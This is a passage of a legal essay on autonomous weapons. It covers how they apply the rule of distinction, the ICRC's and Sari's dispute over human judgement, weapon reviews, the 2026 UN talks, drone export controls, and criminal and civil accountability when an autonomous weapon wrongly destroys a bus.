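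Software in place of the crew would still have had to determine who was in the vehicles. It would not have been influenced by a hope of finding insurgents, however, and someone who favours autonomous weapons could take that as a reason to remove the crew.

### Detecting, classifying and judging status

To comply with the rule of distinction, a machine has to detect that something is there, classify what it is, and determine whether the law allows an attack on it at that moment. Some of these tasks are much harder than others.

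Sari's example, the Israeli Harpy, makes all three fairly easy. Its operators send it to a defined area, where it circles and searches for radar emissions. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on the source if it finds a match. If the radar switches off, the weapon aborts the attack. The operators do not need to know beforehand where any radar is. They decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, and the signal the weapon detects is what puts an object in that category.

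Sari's second example is modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can learn what a type of target looks like and recognise it with a camera. Normally, a pilot assigns each bomb a particular target. Sari imagines a more autonomous version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and chooses among them. This version classifies objects by appearance, so its reliability depends on how closely the features it has learned correspond to what makes an object a lawful target. It must also track the same vehicle from detection to strike.

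Status is hardest to judge when it depends on what people are doing or why. A civilian car is a military objective while it carries soldiers to the front, but usually not afterwards. The ICRC warns that a weapon searching for the utility trucks that enemy soldiers use could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. People are even harder to judge than vehicles. A sensor may mistake a soldier who is bending to lay down a rifle for one who is about to shoulder it. A white flag is ambiguous too, because Belgium and France treat it as surrender while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy for help.

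| Task | Harpy-type weapon, against radars | Camera-guided weapon, against vehicles | Weapon that targets people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Picks up an emission | Finds a shape in an image | Finds a human figure |
| Classify | Matches the signal to a library | Matches learned visual features | Looks for a rifle, uniform or movement |
| Judge status | People settle most of it before launch | Easy for a tank, hard for a borrowed truck | Can change within seconds and may turn on intent |

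### Conditions for lawful use

The title of Homayounnejad's chapter begins with "Ensuring", which suggests that he thinks people can achieve compliance with distinction through design and careful use. As a doctoral student, he also considered in *Precautions in (Autonomous) Attack* whether precautions are "mere rules" or a legal principle. The answer could matter for autonomous weapons because a general principle of care might cover decisions that no specific rule mentions, including those that engineers make years before an attack.

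On the technical side, the ICRC says that a lawful autonomous weapon needs a target profile that fits the legal definition of a military objective, sensors that measure the relevant features accurately, reliable software and accurate strikes. The user must be able to understand and predict the result, which counts against a system that goes on learning after launch. Sari adds that people must set the minimum confidence level at which the system treats an object as a target, and that the system should hold fire below it.

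The operational conditions concern where and for how long a commander uses the weapon. Most current systems already work under tight limits. They attack missiles, radars or warships, usually where there are no civilians, and almost always with a person watching who can stop them. Keeping the area small and the mission short also helps, because less can change between activation and the strike. Even under these conditions, the law may require the commander to use a remotely operated drone instead, if it could do the same job and would let someone cancel the strike when a bus appeared.

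### Whether the rules require a human being

The ICRC objects that none of this can replace human judgement. The treaty requires precautions of "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC takes these to be people, who may use machines for technical work but must themselves determine whether the attack is lawful. Nobody intervenes once an autonomous weapon is active, so they must make this determination at activation for every strike it might carry out, anywhere in its area and for as long as it runs. A commander could perhaps do this if the weapon will run for an hour over open sea, but hardly if it will run for a week over a city.

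The ICRC does not conclude from this that all autonomous weapons are illegal. It wants a treaty banning those that target people and those whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, within limits on time, area and scale, and under effective human supervision.

Wood replies to critics who think the technology itself violates the rule of distinction. In his view, the rule mainly governs how people use weapons. A missile interceptor cannot recognise a surrender, but it doesn't need to, because nobody surrenders to it. A commander can also limit a weapon so that it attacks only where an enemy is clearly still able to fight. This is a good argument against a blanket ban but a weaker reply to the ICRC, because humanitarian law also forbids weapons that nobody can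 direct at a specific military objective, and the ICRC argues that this prohibition covers some systems that keep learning after launch.

Sari attacks the ICRC's reasoning more directly, arguing that the duty of verification concerns the particular object about to be hit, not its category. A person may know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. When a person activates an autonomous weapon, the particular target is not yet known, so nobody can complete the verification then. Anyone who says that only people may make legal assessments must therefore either give up that claim or conclude that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which neither the ICRC nor most states believe.

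Sari finds nothing in the treaty that reserves verification to human beings, and notes that the French text uses the phrase *ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque*, which is not confined to natural persons. The treaty also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian, and a machine that holds fire whenever its confidence is too low would apply that presumption. People must still take part where they can feasibly verify the target better, but in Sari's view not if the military disadvantage of the delay would far outweigh the added protection for civilians.

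Sari finds proportionality a harder problem because, in his view, nobody can weigh the harm from a strike before the weapon has chosen its target. The weapon could then send its data back to a person, which is slow, or do the weighing itself, which Sari thinks is beyond current systems. The only other option is to program it to call off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk, which is the most cautious approach but would severely limit the weapon's usefulness.

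Sari seems right that the text does not settle who or what must do the checking. But his dilemma is weaker than it looks, because the ICRC can reply that a commander need not know which radar the Harpy will hit, as long as everything that could trigger it would be a lawful target. The two positions lead to much the same practice for radars and warships, but differ over weapons that target people or borrowed trucks. The ICRC would prohibit these weapons, while Sari would allow them if the machine could verify targets well enough, though his legal argument does not show that any particular machine can.

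### Testing a weapon before its use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Weizmann thinks this duty arguably binds even states that have not joined the Protocol, since every state must be able to fight lawfully. Reviewers should look at the weapon's actual performance as well as its technical description.

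An armed drone should easily pass an Article 36 review, because its legality depends mostly on how people use it. An autonomous weapon is harder to review because the reviewer has to predict which targets it will select in the conditions where the army expects to use it. The ICRC says a state must repeat the review if a software change, including one from machine learning, affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. However, Article 36 does not make states publish the results, and two honest reviewers could disagree about what the law requires. The ICRC therefore considers reviews essential but no substitute for new international rules.

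### The 2026 UN talks

States have been discussing such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In a draft text of June 2026, the treaty's expert group called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context, but not for constant direct control. Sari complains that the draft does not specify which tasks a commander may leave to a machine.

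The treaty's review conference met in Geneva that November. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The United States wanted five years to discuss optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The conference decides by consensus, so one state can block any decision. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" too. Early on Saturday 21 November, the delegates settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

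They added no new rules. The instrument may be binding or optional. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that the talks will continue until 2028. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding law. One of its legal advisers, Georgia Hinds, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line and that better technology cannot fix this. Her objection is a reason to make new law, whether or not Sari's reading of existing law is correct.

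Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. They did so with anti-personnel landmines, which most states banned in a separate treaty in 1997 after finding this Convention's restrictions too weak. But Russia and the United States never joined that treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not bind them either unless they joined it.

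## Supplying the weapons and answering for unlawful strikes

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, already limits who may receive armed drones, while governments are still arguing about new rules for using autonomous weapons. The treaty covers exports of eight types of conventional weapon, including combat aircraft and missiles, and lawyers generally treat an armed drone as a combat aircraft. Because the treaty lists weapons by type, it applies whether a person or software decides to fire them, although an armed robot unlike any of the eight types might fall outside it. Casey-Maslen, who covers transfer in the book's opening chapter, had earlier co-written a 2016 commentary on the treaty with Andrew Clapham, Gilles Giacca and Sarah Parker.

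### Whether a state may export the drone

In spring 2025, Saudi Arabia asked the United States for more than 100 MQ-9 Reaper drones (Reuters, 2025). The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 but never ratified it, and in 2019 it told the UN that it did not intend to. If the same order went to a government that has joined the treaty, the treaty's rules would apply.

Officials there would start with Article 6, which prohibits some transfers outright. They must refuse the sale if it would breach a Security Council arms embargo or another of their treaty obligations, or if they know, when they authorise it, that the buyer would use the drones for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, such as attacks directed at civilians. There is no embargo on Saudi Arabia, so the decision depends on what the officials know about how it would use the drones.

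They would certainly know about Yemen. The FLAW's *Victims in Court* describes a lawsuit against arms makers by survivors of two Saudi-led coalition strikes there, one of them on a funeral, which killed an estimated 189 people and injured 675. But knowing that a buyer has killed civilians before is different from knowing that it would use these drones to attack civilians, and the coalition blamed the funeral strike on bad information. Article 6 would probably not stop the sale unless such attacks were still going on.

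The officials must then make the risk assessment in Article 7. They ask whether the drones would contribute to or undermine peace and security, and whether the buyer could use them to commit or facilitate a serious violation of humanitarian law or human rights law. They also consider measures that might reduce the danger, such as training the buyer's targeting staff. If an "overriding risk" of such harm remains, they must refuse.

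The treaty does not define "overriding". New Zealand has declared that it will refuse a sale if the risk is substantial, while Switzerland takes the word to cover harm that is more likely than not. A one-in-three chance of serious violations could therefore stop a sale from New Zealand but not from Switzerland. The seller could also argue that a drone, with its cameras, is less likely than a fast jet to hit another funeral by mistake. That argument is reasonable if poor information caused the earlier strikes, but weak if the buyer's commanders did not care whom they hit.

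A British case suggests that such a test requires officials to examine the evidence but leaves them a lot of room in judging it. In 2019 the Court of Appeal in London held that the government had acted unlawfully by licensing arms for Saudi Arabia without assessing whether earlier strikes in Yemen had broken humanitarian law. The court applied Britain's own export criteria, which resemble Article 7. The government then made the assessment, concluded that any violations had been isolated incidents, and resumed licensing in 2020.

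The Missile Technology Control Regime also restricts exports of large drones. It is a voluntary arrangement among 35 states, dating from 1987, that aims to limit the spread of missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest category includes unmanned aircraft that can fly at least 300 kilometres with a payload of at least 500 kilograms. Exports in that category face a "strong presumption of denial", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. In 2020 the first Trump administration relaxed its treatment of selected drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour, including the Reaper, and the Biden administration kept that policy.

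On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and announced that it would review requests for drones case by case, much as it does requests for manned fighter aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. Reuters reported that this opened the way for the Saudi order. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* reports that a U.S. official wanted the United States to stop "ceding that space to Turkey and China". In January 2026 the Commerce Department also eased controls on commercial drones but kept tighter restrictions on military-grade models, according to Fenwick's *BIS Eases Export Control Requirements for Certain Commercial Drones*.

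The missile regime's presumption against exports kept most large American drones from all but a few close allies, though it did not require exporters to consider whom the buyer would attack. The United States now reviews these sales case by case instead, under the president's own arms-transfer policy. Because the United States is not a party to the Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 does not bind the officials conducting the review.

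### Suing or prosecuting the company

If a lawful sale leads to an unlawful strike, the victims may try to hold the manufacturer liable. Stauffer asks whether corporate liability is "an alternative path to accountability". The publisher's description lists domestic civil and criminal law among the regimes the book covers, which suggests that national courts have a role. A company is an attractive defendant because it has money and keeps records of how it designed and tested the weapon.

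El Baroudy (2023), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, draws on a chapter in Casey-Maslen's 2014 volume to identify four points at which a company could be liable: design, production, sale and use. Sale is the most straightforward because shipping drones in breach of an embargo is itself the offence, so a prosecutor need not prove anything about software or a commander's intentions. Holding a firm responsible for what a customer did with a legally sold weapon is much harder.

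The International Criminal Court cannot try the firm, because it has jurisdiction only over natural persons. It could try the firm's executives, but its statute punishes someone who aids a crime only if he acts "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and an executive who sells drones usually does so for the money. Other courts have been less restrictive about companies. In 2014 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon became the first international or mixed criminal tribunal to deal with a corporate defendant, though the defendant was a broadcaster accused of contempt of court, a far lesser offence than a war crime. *The Future of International Criminal Justice is Corporate*, by the legal scholar van Sliedregt, traces a growing recognition of corporate liability in international criminal law.

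For years, foreign victims had more hope of succeeding in American civil courts. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim for a wrong committed "in violation of the law of nations". The Supreme Court later narrowed this route. In 2013 it barred claims over violations outside the United States, in 2018 it ruled out claims against foreign corporations, and in 2021 it held that general corporate activity inside the country does not make a claim domestic.

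Claims over drone strikes seemed able to avoid the territorial limit, since crews operate many drones from American soil. Ra (2025), in *Extraterritoriality in a Nevada Shipping Container*, explored claims against the private contractors that the US drone programme depends on.

The US Supreme Court closed that route on 23 June 2026 in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). Members of the Falun Gong religious movement had sued Cisco for building surveillance technology that, they said, helped the Chinese government find and persecute them. The Court held that judges may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute for violations of international law. It reasoned that this is a job for Congress and that these cases by their nature touch foreign policy. Without a right to sue the main wrongdoer, no one can be held liable for aiding and abetting either. The vote was six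 to three, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*.

Three old claims survive, according to Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA*. They match the offences that the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone described: piracy, violating a safe conduct and infringing the rights of ambassadors. None would help a family whose house a drone has destroyed. Ra's proposal fails even if the contractors themselves helped carry out the strike, because the ruling is not limited to accomplices.

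Congress created an express right to sue over torture and extrajudicial killing in the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. The Court held by eight to one that this Act does not cover aiding and abetting. The Act also applies only to individuals acting under a foreign government's authority, so it does not cover a drone manufacturer or an American crew.

Victims can still bring ordinary injury claims, but Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) calls immunity an almost insurmountable hurdle. The US military is immune from suits over its combat activities and over acts in foreign countries. Its contractors share much of this protection if they built the weapon to government specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. After the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, relatives sued the government and the makers of the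 ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Aegis automates much of its target tracking, so the case is a worrying precedent for victims of autonomous weapons.

Even without these immunities, victims would have to prove a defect. Human Rights Watch notes that a weapon may kill civilians while working as designed, and that a plaintiff may have no comparable weapon to show that a safer design was possible. El Baroudy adds that a manufacturer can protect itself by warning the buyer that the system may be inaccurate. That warning goes to the army and does not reach the people it might have saved.

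The answer to Stauffer's question is therefore close to no for weapons that American companies supply to American forces. It could differ in a country where contractors have weaker immunities or prosecutors can charge a company for an illegal export.

### An autonomous weapon hits a bus

Casey-Maslen's last chapter is about the difficulty of applying international criminal law to autonomous weapons. This difficulty is easiest to see in a case where no one intends to harm civilians. For example, an army at war with its neighbour might send an autonomous weapon to search for armoured vehicles in an area where intelligence reports no civilians. A captain orders the launch and an operator activates the weapon. Its software misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, and the weapon destroys the bus, killing eleven civilians.

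Each possible charge requires a different state of mind:

| Charge | Who might face it | Mental element |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking civilians, at the International Criminal Court | Operator, or captain who ordered the launch | Intent to attack, and awareness that the target is civilian |
| Attacking civilians, as the Yugoslavia tribunal read the crime | The same | Intent to attack, and at least recklessness about whether the target is civilian |
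| Launching a disproportionate attack, at the International Criminal Court | The same | Knowledge that the attack will cause clearly excessive civilian harm |
| Command responsibility | Captain, as the operator's superior | Knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime, and failed to prevent or punish it |

The law punishes directing or launching an attack, and Gaeta (2024) argues in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that the person who uses the weapon does this even if the software picks the target. This answers the first defence a lawyer might raise, that the machine attacked the bus and the operator did not. A soldier who fires a missile that veers off course and hits a school has clearly launched an attack. The same is true when software fails, so the dispute is about what was in the operator's mind.

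The operator believed the weapon would hit only military vehicles and had no reason to doubt it, so he is not guilty of any of the charges in the table. The same goes for the captain, who ordered the launch.

If, on the same facts, the operator had read a test report showing that the software often confuses buses with troop carriers and launched anyway, a court that follows the Yugoslavia tribunal could convict him, because he consciously took the risk. The International Criminal Court probably could not, since he did not know that the vehicle was a bus. Gaeta, following Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law, says that the Court must either stretch "intent" to include serious risk-taking or leave most indiscriminate attacks unpunished. The Court's statute expressly criminalizes disproportionate attacks, but only in wars between states, and the crime requires more knowledge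 than the operator had.

The operator may also be criminally liable for failing to act if he was watching the weapon's camera, saw a bus and could have stopped the attack. According to an Asser Institute summary of Bo's research, this kind of liability requires that the operator be able to supervise and halt the weapon. But an army could then protect its operators from such prosecution by giving them no way to stop an attack. Bo proposes a new treaty duty to keep such control.

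Command responsibility doesn't help in the original version, even though "should have known" is a lower standard than intent. A superior answers for a crime that a subordinate committed, and the operator committed none. The weapon can't be treated as the offending subordinate, since a machine has no intentions and, as Human Rights Watch observes, punishing it would be pointless. If the operator had read the test report and the captain knew of it, the doctrine could apply in the ordinary way, provided that the court accepted recklessness as enough for the operator's crime.

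Programmers are the hardest to convict. A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, and Gaeta notes that programmers usually work in peacetime, with no particular war in view. She therefore thinks that in principle they cannot be guilty of a war crime when the system fails. Bo disagrees, arguing that programmers could be responsible if they understood and foresaw the risk of a crime, because they partly decide how the weapon will apply the law and their control in a sense continues while the army uses it. Gaeta suggests, without settling the question, that the duty to review new weapons could be treated as binding on the individuals involved, who might then be liable for seriously neglecting it.

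Bo's position is more persuasive when a programmer knows that the army is about to use the software in an ongoing war and hides a fault in it. Gaeta's seems right for someone who wrote an image classifier five years earlier. Even in the first case, a prosecutor would have to connect the code to the deaths, and Bo concedes that opaque software may make this impossible.

### How large the accountability gap is

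Human Rights Watch concludes from problems like these that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap, in which a weapon causes unlawful harm and nobody is legally responsible. It accepts that courts could convict someone who deliberately used such a weapon to kill civilians, but it thinks nobody would be liable under criminal or civil law in many foreseeable cases, so it calls for a ban.

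The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replied in 2023 that the law already excuses honest mistakes. A soldier who fires at a car because he sincerely mistakes it for an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. On this view, the gap is an objection to autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one with human soldiers. Heller expects it to be smaller because he thinks machines will misidentify fewer targets.

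This is a strong reply to the claim that the gap is new. In the hypothetical case, a human pilot who made the same honest mistake about the bus would also go free. But the reply depends on comparing human and machine errors. Bo (2025) argues in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody can do this at present, because armies do not publish reliable statistics on human targeting errors. Bo also objects to treating people and machines as rivals. Most armies use them together, and their errors combine. In one account of Lavender, an Israeli program that proposed people as targets, an officer described spending about 20 seconds on each before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. Although a person made the final decision, it is hard to say whether a wrong target would have been the officer's error or the program's.

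Bo writes that by May 2025 nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system. Bo expects prosecutors to rely more on failures to supervise and on risks that the accused could foresee. This approach could lead courts to blame a junior operator while the people who bought and approved the weapon escape blame, just as investigators blamed the pilots for some aircraft accidents although automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

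Others also want to work with existing criminal law. Gaeta and Bo, in *Introduction*, present the results of a four-year research project on war crimes and autonomous weapons, published in 2024. Its contributors examine, among other things, superior responsibility, mistakes of fact and whether a machine could itself be criminally liable. The editors favour closing any gaps through old or new theories of human responsibility and regulating how states develop and use the weapons. The cleanest amendment would make recklessness a sufficient mental state for conviction at the International Criminal Court. The operator who ignored the test report could then be convicted, but everyone in the original case would still rightly be acquitted, because none of them did anything blameworthy.

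Crootof (2016) argues in *War torts* that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that nobody can or should go to prison for them. Crootof proposes making the state liable for a "war tort" instead, much as industrial accidents in the nineteenth century led courts to develop modern injury law. Human Rights Watch had objected a year earlier to a related idea, compensation without proof of fault, because it neither punishes nor condemns anyone. That objection matters for a reckless commander, but much less for the families of the people on the bus, who would get nothing from a criminal trial that ended in an acquittal.

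Part of what Crootof wants may already be law. Gaeta argues that a state's armed forces are its organs, so whatever they do with a weapon counts as the state's act, including an attack that goes wrong because of a software failure. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable, where appropriate, to pay compensation. Bérénice Boutin thinks the link to human conduct becomes too weak when nobody can intervene after launch, and would instead treat the weapon as acting under the state's direction and control. Gaeta's view is simpler and more convincing, since soldiers still chose to launch the weapon.

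But a state is responsible for its act only if the act also breaks a rule. Abhimanyu Jain, who worked on the same research project, argues that a reasonable and honest mistake does not violate the ban on attacking civilians. Gaeta and Bo disagree because the ban contains no exception for mistakes. On their view, the state that destroyed the bus is already responsible. If Jain is right, that state owes nothing under the ban, and Crootof's war tort would fill a gap in the law.

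Even then, the families may have nowhere to bring a claim. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Germany was immune from suits in Italian courts over Nazi war crimes, and the same immunity would normally protect a state that uses autonomous weapons. The victims' own government could take up their case if it wanted to and the other state had accepted a court's jurisdiction. A war tort would therefore do little for the families unless states also agreed to a tribunal or claims commission that could hear such cases and see the military's data.
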